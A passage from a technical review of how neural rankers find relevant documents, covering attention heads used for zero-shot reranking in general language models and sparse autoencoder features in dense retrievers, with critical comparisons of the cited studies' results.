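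Perlman and colleagues describe their account as correlational. LoRA changed both the matrices that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies from there, and the ablations removed both changes together. The better ranking could therefore come entirely from what the heads copy, with the shift in attention a side effect. Restoring the original weights only in the matrices that determine attention would test this. If ranking then got much worse, the shifts towards query words and rare words would be part of how RankLlama ranks.

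## Attention heads that find relevant documents in general language models

RankLlama's base model ordered passages no better than chance when it had a scoring layer but no fine-tuning. Such models may still contain information about relevance, and attention weights offer another way to read it out. Several groups have used these weights to rank documents with language models they hadn't fine-tuned for ranking.

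### Ranking by attention

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) introduced the method, in-context re-ranking or ICR, in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. They put all the candidate documents in one prompt, followed by the query, so that every query token can attend to every document. A document's score is the attention that its tokens receive from the query tokens, summed over all heads:

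$$s_q(d)=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d}\alpha^{h}_{tj}$$

Here α is the attention from query token *t* to document token *j* in head *h*, and |*q*| is the number of query tokens.

Some documents attract attention whatever the query is. In the models that Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su tested, documents at the beginning and end of the prompt received more of it, as did titles, names and punctuation marks. To correct for this, they run the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtract the result:

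$$s(d)=s_q(d)-s_{\text{N/A}}(d)$$

They do this token by token, and drop tokens with unusually negative values before adding up the rest.

Suppose we use one head to score documents A and B for the query "Quebec population". "Quebec" sends 0.30 of its attention to A and 0.12 to B, and "population" sends 0.10 to A and 0.20 to B. The average is 0.20 for A and 0.16 for B, so A ranks first. If "N/A" sends 0.12 to A and 0.03 to B, perhaps because A comes first in the prompt, subtracting these values gives corrected scores of 0.08 for A and 0.13 for B, and B ranks first.

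Removing the correction lowered the average NDCG@10 of the open model Llama 3.1 8B on a scientific and a financial dataset from 0.571 to 0.500. Keeping the correction but using only the last query token lowered it to 0.463.

On 11 datasets, ICR with Llama averaged 0.491, compared with 0.401 for BM25 and 0.486 for RankGPT, a method that prompts the model to write out a ranking. With Mistral 7B, ICR's lead over RankGPT was larger (0.466 against 0.401), mostly because Mistral produced a correctly formatted ranking only 34% of the time.

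These are good results for a model without a ranking layer, but not exceptional ones. On the 2019 TREC web questions, ICR with Llama reached only 0.571, well below the 0.732 that Ebrahimi and colleagues measured for a tiny cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su suspect that Llama 3.1 had some training on MS MARCO ranking data too, which may have skewed its attention.)

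#### Length and input order

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su argue that ICR doesn't favour long documents, because each query token's attention sums to one. But a fixed total doesn't prevent longer documents from getting a larger share. If a query token spread its attention evenly, a 300-word document would get three times as much as a 100-word one.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, tested ICR on over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Without the "N/A" correction, ICR scored the relevant document above the long one in 27% of cases with Mistral and 31% with Llama. The correction raised these figures to 57% and 59%. Longer documents therefore tend to score higher under ICR, whereas BM25 penalizes length.

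The order of the input also matters. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, usually gave the models BM25's candidates in BM25's order, but also tried shuffling them. Shuffling lowered ICR's average on BEIR from 0.485 to 0.428 with Llama, and from 0.428 to 0.226 with Qwen2.5 7B. BM25 scores 0.384 on these datasets. Much of the Qwen model's apparent skill seems to have come from its position bias preserving BM25's ranking.

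### Choosing heads

ICR adds up attention from all heads, including many that have nothing to do with relevance. To find the useful ones, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention each head sent from the question to the relevant passage, using 128 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They called the 16 heads with the highest averages, about 1.6% of Llama's 1,024, query-focused retrieval heads, or QR heads. Scoring documents with only these heads raised the BEIR average from 0.485 to 0.497, and from 0.428 to 0.475 when the candidates were shuffled.

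#### Why high attention is not enough

The rule ignores how much attention a head gives to irrelevant documents. Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.40 to a distractor, while head B gives them 0.10 and 0.02. The rule chooses A over B, even though A ranks the distractor above the relevant document.

An attention head can give relevant documents more attention than another head does and still rank documents less well. *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3-4B. Head 3.5 gives more attention to relevant candidates than head 15.11 does (0.149 against 0.139), but it also attends heavily to the other candidates. Only 18% of its attention to candidates goes to relevant ones, compared with 30% for head 15.11. Sorting by head 3.5 alone gives an NDCG@10 of 0.609, compared with 0.701 for head 15.11.

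Tran and colleagues therefore score each head by how well it separates the relevant document *d*⁺ from a set of distractors *D*⁻:

$$S(h)=\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in D^-}e^{s_h(d)/\tau}}$$

where *s*<sub>h</sub> is the attention a document gets in head *h*, and the temperature τ sets how strictly the formula compares documents. With τ = 0.1, head A scores 0.27 and head B 0.69. Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 that an embedding model had found similar to the question. They call the eight best heads contrastive retrieval heads, or CoRe heads.

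This formula doesn't fully solve the problem at the higher temperature, τ = 0.1. Suppose a head gives 0.05 to the relevant document and 0.001 to each of 49 distractors. It ranks perfectly but scores only 0.03. A head that gives 0.30 to the relevant document, 0.40 to one distractor and nothing to the others scores 0.16, although it ranks a distractor first. With τ = 0.001, the two heads score almost exactly 1 and 0. Tran and colleagues used 0.1 for Llama and Qwen, and 0.001 for Mistral and IBM's Granite. They report that the results change little over a wide range of temperatures, so heads of the second kind may be rare.

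#### Two tests with opposite results

Tran and colleagues found that CoRe heads were better than QR heads in all four of their models. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, compared the same methods and found the reverse. The average NDCG@10 on BEIR was:

| Test | Model | First stage | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
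| Tran and colleagues: 40 candidates from a bi-encoder | Mistral 7B | 0.491 | 0.479 | 0.489 | 0.509 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| | Granite 3.2 8B | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Tian and colleagues: 200 candidates from BM25 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.425 | 0.369 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.384 | 0.465 | 0.486 | 0.472 |
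| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.384 | 0.430 | 0.442 | 0.440 |

The type of candidate may explain the difference. The contrastive rule selects heads that can reject passages similar in meaning to the question, and a bi-encoder retrieves many such passages. Tran and colleagues report that CoRe heads also perform better with BM25's candidates. However, most of their BM25 figures for Mistral, Llama and Granite are identical to the bi-encoder figures, which looks like a copying error, so the result can't confirm or rule out this explanation. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, both groups found CoRe heads better on average.

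The table also shows that reranking with attention adds little to a good first stage. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question, reranking with Llama lowered the bi-encoder's score from 0.867 to 0.787 with all heads, 0.746 with QR heads and 0.823 with CoRe heads. Tran and colleagues think their prompt is partly responsible, since it is worded to find information relevant to the query rather than questions with the same meaning. Prompts written for each task gave better results.

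### How many heads, and where

Ranking documents takes very few heads. On Natural Questions, ranking was best with nine CoRe heads in Mistral and four in Llama, and adding more made it worse. Yan and colleagues found that two heads in Qwen3-4B did about as well as any larger number, and that using the top 64 put noticeably fewer relevant documents in the top three.

Information about relevance is widespread among attention heads, though the selected heads carry a cleaner version of it. When Zhang and colleagues picked 16 Llama heads at random and shuffled the candidates, those heads still scored 0.375. A random order would average about 0.02 with one relevant document among 200.

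Yan and colleagues' results show that adding heads doesn't help because the heads mostly make the same mistakes. Their best head, 23.10, put 55% of the relevant candidates in its top three. Other heads typically found only 8% to 9% of those it missed, while the embedding model that had supplied the candidates found 24%.

The selected heads lie mostly in the middle of the network. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and seven of its eight CoRe heads are in layers 13 and 14. The top eight QR heads are in layers 13 to 20, and three heads (13.1, 13.18 and 14.13) appear on both lists. In RankLlama, which builds on an older Llama model, the attention corrections that mattered most were in layers 10 to 18. Fine-tuning may therefore adjust heads that already find relevant text, but nobody has checked whether the same heads are involved.

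Tran and colleagues also removed the last half of the layers and found almost no change in ranking quality, which they take as evidence that later layers contribute little. For Llama, this result was inevitable because all eight CoRe heads are in layer 14 or earlier, and layers 15 and below don't depend on later ones, so the heads' attention is unchanged. Removing the layers saves about 20% of the time and 40% of the memory, but the experiment can't show whether later layers matter when the model itself judges relevance.

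#### Layer by layer

In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ranked documents using the attention from one layer at a time. In all five models they tested, ranking quality rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. On TREC questions, the best layer was 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 10 of 28 in Qwen3 0.6B.

Using only four neighbouring layers around the peak, instead of all layers, raised the BEIR average from 0.447 to 0.471 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.439 to 0.448 in Mistral, but barely changed it in Llama (0.481 to 0.483) or Qwen3 0.6B (0.418 to 0.416). It also cut total scoring time by at least 31%, because the model can stop after the last of the four layers.

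Layers 15 to 18 of Llama contain none of its eight CoRe heads. The heads in those layers and the CoRe heads can each rank documents about as well as the whole network or better, which is more evidence that the signal is redundant. A layer's score depends on all 32 of its heads, so the best layer doesn't have to contain the best heads.

When Chen, Zhuang and colleagues used the best layer for each BRIGHT dataset, Llama averaged 0.209, slightly above the 0.205 of a 14-billion-parameter reranker trained to reason. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit, because they picked the layers using the test answers. With all layers, Llama scored 0.175. Performance peaked in the middle layers on nearly all the datasets. The exception was questions about Pony, a rare programming language, where earlier layers did best. They suggest that formal syntax is the reason, but the position of the peak may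 mean little, because even the best Llama layer scored 0.039 there, below BM25's 0.043.

### Different heads for different queries

Tian and colleagues asked whether each query needs its own heads. They first kept the 64 heads that individually ranked documents best. For each training query from MS MARCO, they searched for the combination of up to eight heads with the highest NDCG@10, adding one head at a time and then trying swaps. They then trained a small network, the router, to predict these combinations from the language model's representation of the query.

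Routing improved the BEIR average by 0.005 to 0.010 over QR heads, and the BRIGHT average by 0.003 to 0.006 over CoRe heads. These small gains don't suggest that the useful heads vary much between queries. The best combination for a training query may be best partly by luck, since NDCG for a single query can depend on one or two documents. The router may be most useful for choosing between kinds of heads, because it did well on both benchmarks and neither fixed set did well on both.

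### Attention from a reasoning trace

Yan and colleagues changed which tokens the attention comes from. In their system, RE³RANK, a language model reads the question and candidates and writes out its reasoning. A second copy of the model then reads all of this text. Each candidate's score is the attention it receives from the reasoning tokens in two selected heads.

They compared this with attention from the question, also in two heads, on nine datasets that include multi-step questions, novels and long conversations:

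| Qwen3-4B | Attention from the question | Attention from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.761 | 0.775 |
| After training | 0.803 | 0.822 |

The figures are average NDCG@10. Reasoning helps, but training the models to rank helps more. After training, RE³RANK beat all 11 rerankers that Yan and colleagues compared it with, including some with 32 billion parameters.

The gain could come from word matching rather than a deeper comparison by the heads. The model generates its reasoning after processing the candidates, so it can repeat names and phrases from the documents it identifies as relevant. A head that only matches words would then attend to those documents. In that case, the model would identify the relevant documents while generating its reasoning, and the heads would only match the repeated words to their source.

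### What the heads compute

Word matching could explain much of this. A head could attend from each query word only to the same word in the documents, dividing its attention equally among the occurrences. If "Quebec" occurs five times in the candidates and "city" 50 times, each "Quebec" would receive 0.20 and each "city" 0.02. Such a head would score documents higher for repeating a word and for matching rare words, as TF and IDF do. Because attention weights sum to one over the whole list, a model with a hundred documents in its prompt can infer from the prompt which words are rare, which a cross-encoder cannot do. Good ranking alone is therefore not evidence that a head matches meaning.

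The results show signs of word matching. ICR does worse than RankGPT on DBPedia, where many wrong answers share words with the query. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su attribute this to the models' bias towards shared words.

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su also give examples that seem to go beyond it. One query contains the false claim that Krzysztof Kieslowski directed "Night of the Living Dead". ICR ranked the film's page first, with high attention on its real director, George A. Romero. BM25 and RankGPT both ranked a Kieslowski film first. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, ICR's advantage over RankGPT was 0.26 for passages that contradict a claim and 0.09 for passages that support one. The researchers see this as a sign of reasoning.

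A simpler mechanism might produce the same pattern. Many language models contain induction heads, which attend from a word to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of that word. At "directed by" in the query, such a head would attend to "George" in the document without detecting any contradiction. This mechanism would also fit another example, a question about bond quotes, where the strongest signals came from phrases such as "price is" and "yield is", in which "is" follows a word from the question.

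Neither kind of matching easily explains a third example. The query is for the spouse of an unnamed antislavery speaker and newspaper publisher. The name "Frederick Douglass" received more attention than average in both documents needed for the answer. The model may have connected the description with the name, but this is one hand-picked case.

Earlier research identified "retrieval heads", which attend to a word in the prompt while the model copies it into its answer. They are related to the heads that find relevant documents, but not the same. None of Llama's top eight retrieval heads are CoRe heads, and in Tran and colleagues' test those eight ranked documents about as well as all heads together (0.500 against 0.502). However, Zhang and colleagues chose heads by their attention to a single sentence planted in unrelated text, and these ranked shuffled documents almost as well as heads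 chosen on real questions (0.468 against 0.475). The heads may therefore have a general role in finding text relevant to a question.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the mechanism. Small edits to the candidate documents, like those used on TAS-B and on MiniLM's matching heads, would help clarify it. Researchers could append a query word to one document and a related word to another, then compare how much attention each document gains. If the related word also increased attention, that would be direct evidence that the heads match meaning.

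### Does the model use these heads?

So far, the evidence is that attention in these heads predicts relevance. The model's own answers might still not depend on them.

Zhang and colleagues' masking test is the main causal evidence. When they disabled 32 QR heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the model failed almost completely to find a sentence planted in a long irrelevant text. Disabling 32 of the copying heads did much less damage, even though researchers had originally identified those heads with this same task. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling the top 16 QR heads also did more harm than disabling the top 16 copying heads, but the gap narrowed when they disabled 32 of each.

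The model therefore needs QR heads to find a planted sentence and answer from it. Ranking documents is a different task, because many candidates may be on the right topic and the model has to compare them. These studies don't show whether the model needs QR heads for ranking, since none of them disabled the heads and then had the model write a ranking.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues compared rankings from a model's attention with rankings from the same model's choices. They used Llama 3.1 8B and eight datasets, on which BM25 averaged 0.436. For the model's choices, they tested listwise ranking and a setwise method, in which the model repeatedly picks the best of three documents. They read each choice either from the text the model generated or from the probabilities it assigned to the document labels.

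| Documents per prompt | Attention, all layers | Attention, layers 13 to 18 | Written answer | Label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (listwise) | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.428 | 0.365 |
| 20 (listwise) | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| 3 (setwise) | 0.461 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.467 |

Attention finds relevant documents better than the model's written answer does when there are 100 documents, but worse when there are 20 or three. Attention does at least as well with three documents as with 100, although Chen, Zhuang and colleagues conclude that it needs to see the whole list. The clearer trend is that the written answer improves a lot when the model has fewer documents to compare.

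The attention scores include the "N/A" correction, which requires a second run that the model doesn't have when it writes an answer. Without the correction, attention in layers 13 to 18 scored 0.393, below both the written ranking and BM25. The result for 100 documents is therefore weak evidence that the model has information about relevance that it fails to use in its answer.

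## What sparse autoencoders find in dense retrievers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Unlike patching and probing, this doesn't require them to start with a signal they already have in mind, such as term frequency. SAEs became popular for studying language models, and several groups have since applied them to dense retrievers.

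### From an embedding to a list of features

A retriever represents each text as a vector, called an embedding, that may have 768 entries, but texts collectively cover far more than 768 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit the extra concepts into the vector by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as each text involves only a few of the concepts.

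Suppose a vector with two entries has to represent three subjects: kidneys at (1, 0), music at (−0.5, 0.87) and taxes at (−0.5, −0.87). A first entry of −0.5 could mean music or taxes, so that entry has no meaning of its own. The meaning is in the directions, and an SAE tries to recover them. For an embedding *x*, it computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

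The first step is the encoder. It produces a code *z* with many more entries than *x*, and TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding as a constant vector *b* plus a weighted sum of *k* directions, which are columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. Each column is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of *z* is the feature's activation. (The vector *c* holds the encoder's own constants.)

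Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the rebuilt embedding as close as possible to the original. The older kind of SAE has no TopK step and uses the loss

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where the second term pushes most activations to zero. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. The top-*k* variant avoids the problem by fixing the number of active features, so it can train on the first term alone.

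SAE features seem easier to read than single embedding entries. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts. They had a language model describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, whether the feature would be active in a new text. These predictions were better for SAE features than for entries of the original embeddings on all six datasets.

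### Splitting a score into features

Bouchacourt and Brison rank passages by the cosine similarity of the codes. Once each code is scaled to length 1, the score is a sum of products, one for each feature that is active in both texts. For the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", four features explain most of the difference between a relevant passage and an irrelevant one:

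| Feature | Query | Relevant passage | Contribution | Irrelevant passage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.340 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to 0.594 for the relevant passage and 0.424 for the irrelevant one, about three quarters of each passage's full score. The last label suggests that feature descriptions can be unreliable. The query has nothing to do with a pandemic, so the feature probably responds to questions about the impact of one thing on another.

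The same breakdown can explain a mistake. For a question about laboratory monitoring of newborns who take retinoids, a passage about acne patients ranked 4th and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The acne passage repeats the words "laboratory" and "monitoring". The passage with the answer lists the blood tests to perform but uses neither word, and its activations for the "laboratory" and "surveillance" features are zero. These two features seem to behave more like terms than concepts.

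All this explains the ranking by codes, which is not the retriever's own ranking. The retriever compares full embeddings, and their dot product has more terms. Let *z* and *y* be the codes of the query and the document, *w*<sub>i</sub> the feature directions, each of length 1, and *e* and *f* whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Leaving out the constant *b*,

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i z_i y_i+\sum_{i\neq j} z_i y_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)+\big(\hat q\cdot f+e\cdot\hat d+e\cdot f\big)$$

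Only the first sum consists of features that the two texts share. The second exists because the directions overlap, and the last group comes from reconstruction error.

Suppose a query has activations of 2 for "kidney stones" and 1 for "quality of life", and a document has 3 for "kidney stones" and 2 for "surgery". The shared feature contributes 2 × 3 = 6. If the directions of any two different features have a dot product of 0.1, these pairs add 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 0.9. If the error terms add up to −0.4, the score is 6.5, and an explanation that lists only the shared feature covers most of it. But with 128 active features in each text, there are over 16,000 pairs of different features, and their small contributions could together decide the order of two documents with similar scores. The constant *b* adds further terms, one of which favours certain documents regardless of the query.

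### Steering a retriever

*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) trained an SAE on embeddings from BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, and edited the features to steer BGE's search results. The feature numbers go up to 194,488, so the SAE has at least that many features.

A small reconstruction error can still upset a ranking if it moves two close documents in different directions. Kang and colleagues therefore added a retrieval loss. For each query they sampled 16 relevant documents and used a softmax to turn the documents' scores into shares *P* that sum to one. The loss compares the shares before and after reconstruction:

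$$\sum_{d} P(q,d)\,\ln\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)}$$

The retrieval loss is zero when the rebuilt embeddings give the same shares as the originals. With 128 active features, the rebuilt embeddings kept 96% of BGE's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, and the codes alone kept 92%. On other BEIR datasets, the figures were 92% and 81%. The retrieval loss mattered most for the codes, which scored 0.331 on MS MARCO with it and 0.276 without it.

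The loss uses BGE's own scores as its target, which keeps the SAE's scores close to the retriever's. Bouchacourt and Brison trained with relevance labels instead, and their codes ranked documents from the training collection better than the original embeddings did. This improvement is useful for search, but it means the SAE is no longer just a description of the retriever.

#### What the features look like

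Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini name each feature based on words that activate it. A passage about divorce lawyers' fees activates a feature named "cost, pricing, expenses, rates, income", as expected, but also one named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". The second feature seems to respond to the word "court" in both its meanings, much as a BM25 term would match both.

Some of the feature names are useless. The query "best wr in nfl history" activates a feature called "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the naming procedure rather than football. Another feature, "stimuli, patterns, response, signals, activation", activates on questions about eyeglasses, eucalyptus and children's coughs.

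#### Editing the embeddings

To steer the retriever, Kang and colleagues raise a feature's activation and rebuild the embedding. Adding an amount *a* of feature *i* to a document changes its dot product with the query by

$$a\,(q\cdot w_i)$$

The score is computed directly from the embedding, with no further network layers, so editing a feature always changes the score unless the query embedding is perpendicular to the feature's direction.

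One test amplified each query's most active feature in the documents known to be relevant, which raised mean reciprocal rank to a perfect 1.0. Bouchacourt and Brison call this test closed-loop, because the same relevant documents determine what to edit and how to score the result. The criticism seems right, because adding enough of any direction that points towards the query would lift the relevant documents to the top, even if the direction had no meaning.

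Their examples of editing only the query are more informative. For "What is a major influence on automotive emissions?", they amplified a feature named "climate, weather, precipitation, seasons, diversity". The number of top-five documents related to that subject rose from two to five, and one of the retrieved passages linked smog to traffic and sunshine. The number rose in nine of the ten edits they list for two embedding models. These are selected examples, but they suggest that some features do help retrieve documents that fit their names.

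### Named features as index terms

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on SimLM, a bi-encoder, using the 8.8 million passages and about half a million queries of MS MARCO. Each SAE has 32 times as many features as the embedding has entries, or 24,576 for SimLM's 768. They used BatchTopK, a variant in which *k* is the average number of active features per input, so a complicated passage can have more than a simple one.

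To check whether a feature has a clear meaning, they showed a language model nine passages that strongly activate it and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the 2019 TREC test, where SimLM scores 0.714 and ordinary BM25 0.506, the results were:

| Active features | Variance not reconstructed | NDCG@10, rebuilt embeddings | NDCG@10, features as index terms | Odd one out found |
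|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 0.589 | 0.643 | 86% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.664 | 0.686 | 76% |

More active features preserve the ranking better but are harder to interpret.

For the fourth column, Park and colleagues built a search index that uses features instead of words. They scored passages with BM25, using a feature's activation as its term frequency, the sum of a passage's activations as its length, and the number of passages that activate the feature to compute IDF. They also applied saturation to the query's activations. This rule ranked passages better than the dot product of the rebuilt embeddings did, even though the index kept at most 24 features per passage in the first row and 65 in the second.

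The features can match texts that share no important words. Park and colleagues collected 988 MS MARCO queries for which BM25 failed to place the passage marked relevant in its top 1,000. Mean reciprocal rank on these queries was 0.143 for the index with 128 active features and 0.185 for SimLM. One of the queries has "womb" where the passage has "uterus", and both activate a feature named "Uterine anatomy and health significance". For "when does the fall start", the features shared with the relevant passage include "Temperature variability in October weather", which is about the subject, and "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", which seems to detect the word itself.

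#### What readable features prove

Given descriptions of the features active in one passage, annotators picked that passage out of ten in 94.3% of cases. The other nine were random, so any hint of the topic would usually have been enough.

In a harder test, annotators predicted which of two passages SimLM ranks higher for a query. They saw the passages as well as the features, so in many cases they could have guessed correctly by judging relevance alone. Judging relevance would give the wrong answer when SimLM ranked an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and the relevant one below it, yet annotators were right in 92.1% of these cases. The features therefore seem to convey something about SimLM's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

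Readable features alone would be much weaker evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic scores for feature descriptions and for reconstruction were similar to those for trained models. A likely reason is that a random network still gives different vectors to different words. A network that has learned nothing can therefore have easily described features, such as one that is active whenever "bridge" occurs.

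### One match, two explanations

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to explain why a retriever matched a particular query and document. They argue that the reasons for a match are often only implicit in a document's embedding, so an ordinary SAE may miss them. For each training document, they had a language model write a summary, a statement of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. They then trained small networks to predict the embeddings of these three texts from the document's embedding.

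They applied this to the retriever e5-large, with an SAE that allows 256 active features per text, but they don't give the dictionary size. The SAE was trained on embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts. An explanation lists every feature active in both the query and at least one of the document's four vectors (the original and the three predicted ones).

One example pairs a question about Marx's account of profit with a passage about surplus value. An ordinary SAE finds two shared features, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". *Xetrieval* finds three that are much more useful to a reader: "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

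But the retriever, the texts and the score are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how Cai and colleagues trained and applied the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that features depend on such choices because, among other reasons, an SAE may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may take over part of a broader one. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a top-*k* SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features but 23.4% with 50. A feature's absence from a code is therefore poor evidence that the embedding lacks the concept.

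The two most specific features in the Marx example are also inactive in the passage's original embedding and appear only in the predicted embeddings, which the retriever's score doesn't use. Cai and colleagues found that adding the predicted embeddings to the score changes the ranking, raising e5-large's average NDCG@10 on seven datasets from 0.615 to 0.642. The explanation could therefore describe why the passage is relevant rather than why the retriever gave it a high score.

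#### Testing the explanations

Cai and colleagues therefore removed the selected directions from the original document embedding. An embedding can extend along a direction even if the SAE leaves that feature inactive. For a single direction *w* of length 1, and again ignoring the constant, removal changes the dot product with the query to

$$q\cdot d-(w\cdot d)(w\cdot q)$$

Similarity fell on all seven datasets, and the average drop was larger than the drop from removing the ordinary SAE's shared features. This shows that the original embeddings contain something along these directions.

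The comparison with the ordinary SAE is biased towards *Xetrieval*, however. The formula shows that removing a feature lowers the dot product whenever its direction points towards both texts, which is usually the case for features active in both. To remove equal numbers of features, Cai and colleagues took all the shared features from the ordinary SAE, but only the most strongly active ones from *Xetrieval*'s longer list. This selection would produce a larger drop even if *Xetrieval*'s features were no better. Ranking both lists and taking the same number from the top of each would be fairer.

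Their steering test avoids the closed loop in the work on BGE. They used 30% of the queries to find features that relevant pairs share more often than irrelevant pairs, then scaled those features for the other 70%. Because they scaled both the query and the document, doubling a shared feature's activation quadruples its contribution. Suppressing the chosen features lowered NDCG@10 on most datasets, and amplifying them maintained or raised it. Amplifying an equal number of other features lowered it. The exception was a collection of short tweets on many topics. So some features contribute to good rankings across a whole task, including for queries not used to choose them.

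Cai and colleagues also compared their descriptions with those from an untrained SAE, which did worse. This shows that training the SAE helps, but the retriever was fully trained in both cases. Only an SAE on a retriever with random weights would address the problem that Heap and colleagues found.

### A vocabulary that BM25 can score

The studies so far apply SAEs to one vector per text. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the final vector of every token, before the retriever combines these vectors into one. Its SAEs have 32,768 features, about as many as there are tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and allow 16 active features per token. The paper trains them only to reconstruct vectors from general web text, with no queries or relevance labels.

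To represent a text, they sum each feature's activations over all the tokens and take the square root. They then score documents with BM25, treating features as terms and these values as term frequencies, and weight each term by its value in the query. Their default *k*₁ is 8, far above the usual 1.2, but the square root also dampens large activations. In a document of average length, raising a feature's total activation from 1 to 9 multiplies its contribution to the score by 2.45.

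They tested two single-vector retrievers, Contriever and Nomic, and one multi-vector retriever of the ColBERT type, GTE-ModernColBERT. As a control, they used BERT without any retrieval training. The averages over 15 BEIR datasets were:

| Model | NDCG@10, model's own scoring | NDCG@10, BM25 on its features |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without retrieval training | Not tested | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
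| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The features' small lead over Nomic's own scoring depends on tuning BM25's constants for each dataset. With the default constants, the features average 0.527 on the 14 datasets for which Clavié and colleagues give figures, compared with 0.530 for Nomic.

The features' frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, the pattern in ordinary language where the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. However, an unusually large number of features are active almost everywhere. Kang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in BGE, but with fewer very common features.

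A language model sorted the features into three types. About a third are lexical, such as one for the word "bridge" in any context. About a tenth cover a narrow meaning, such as the one shared by "buy" and "purchase". The rest, more than half, cover broad topics such as archaeology. The lexical features alone would explain part of the Zipf-like pattern, because a feature that is active at every occurrence of "bridge" is as common as the word.

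### Does the retriever reuse BM25?

*Latent Terms* applies the BM25 formula to features from a dense retriever. It counts how many documents activate each feature, applies the saturation and adjusts for length. The retriever supplies only the vocabulary and the activations, and its own score is a cosine similarity, so the result does not show that dense retrievers have rediscovered BM25.

The results for Contriever even count against the idea. BM25 on Contriever's features ranks documents better than Contriever does, so it can't be an accurate account of how Contriever ranks them. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector retrieval, Contriever found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20, while BM25 on its features found 51%. The token vectors evidently encode a lot of information that the final score doesn't use.

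#### Which vocabularies suit the formula

Clavié and colleagues argue that BM25 works because of the features' frequencies. On five datasets, Nomic's features scored 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product. If the activations contained the right rarity weights, the dot product should have done better. However, a dot product of summed activations also favours long documents, so the gap could come from BM25's length adjustment as much as from IDF. Removing saturation, length adjustment and IDF one at a time would separate their effects.

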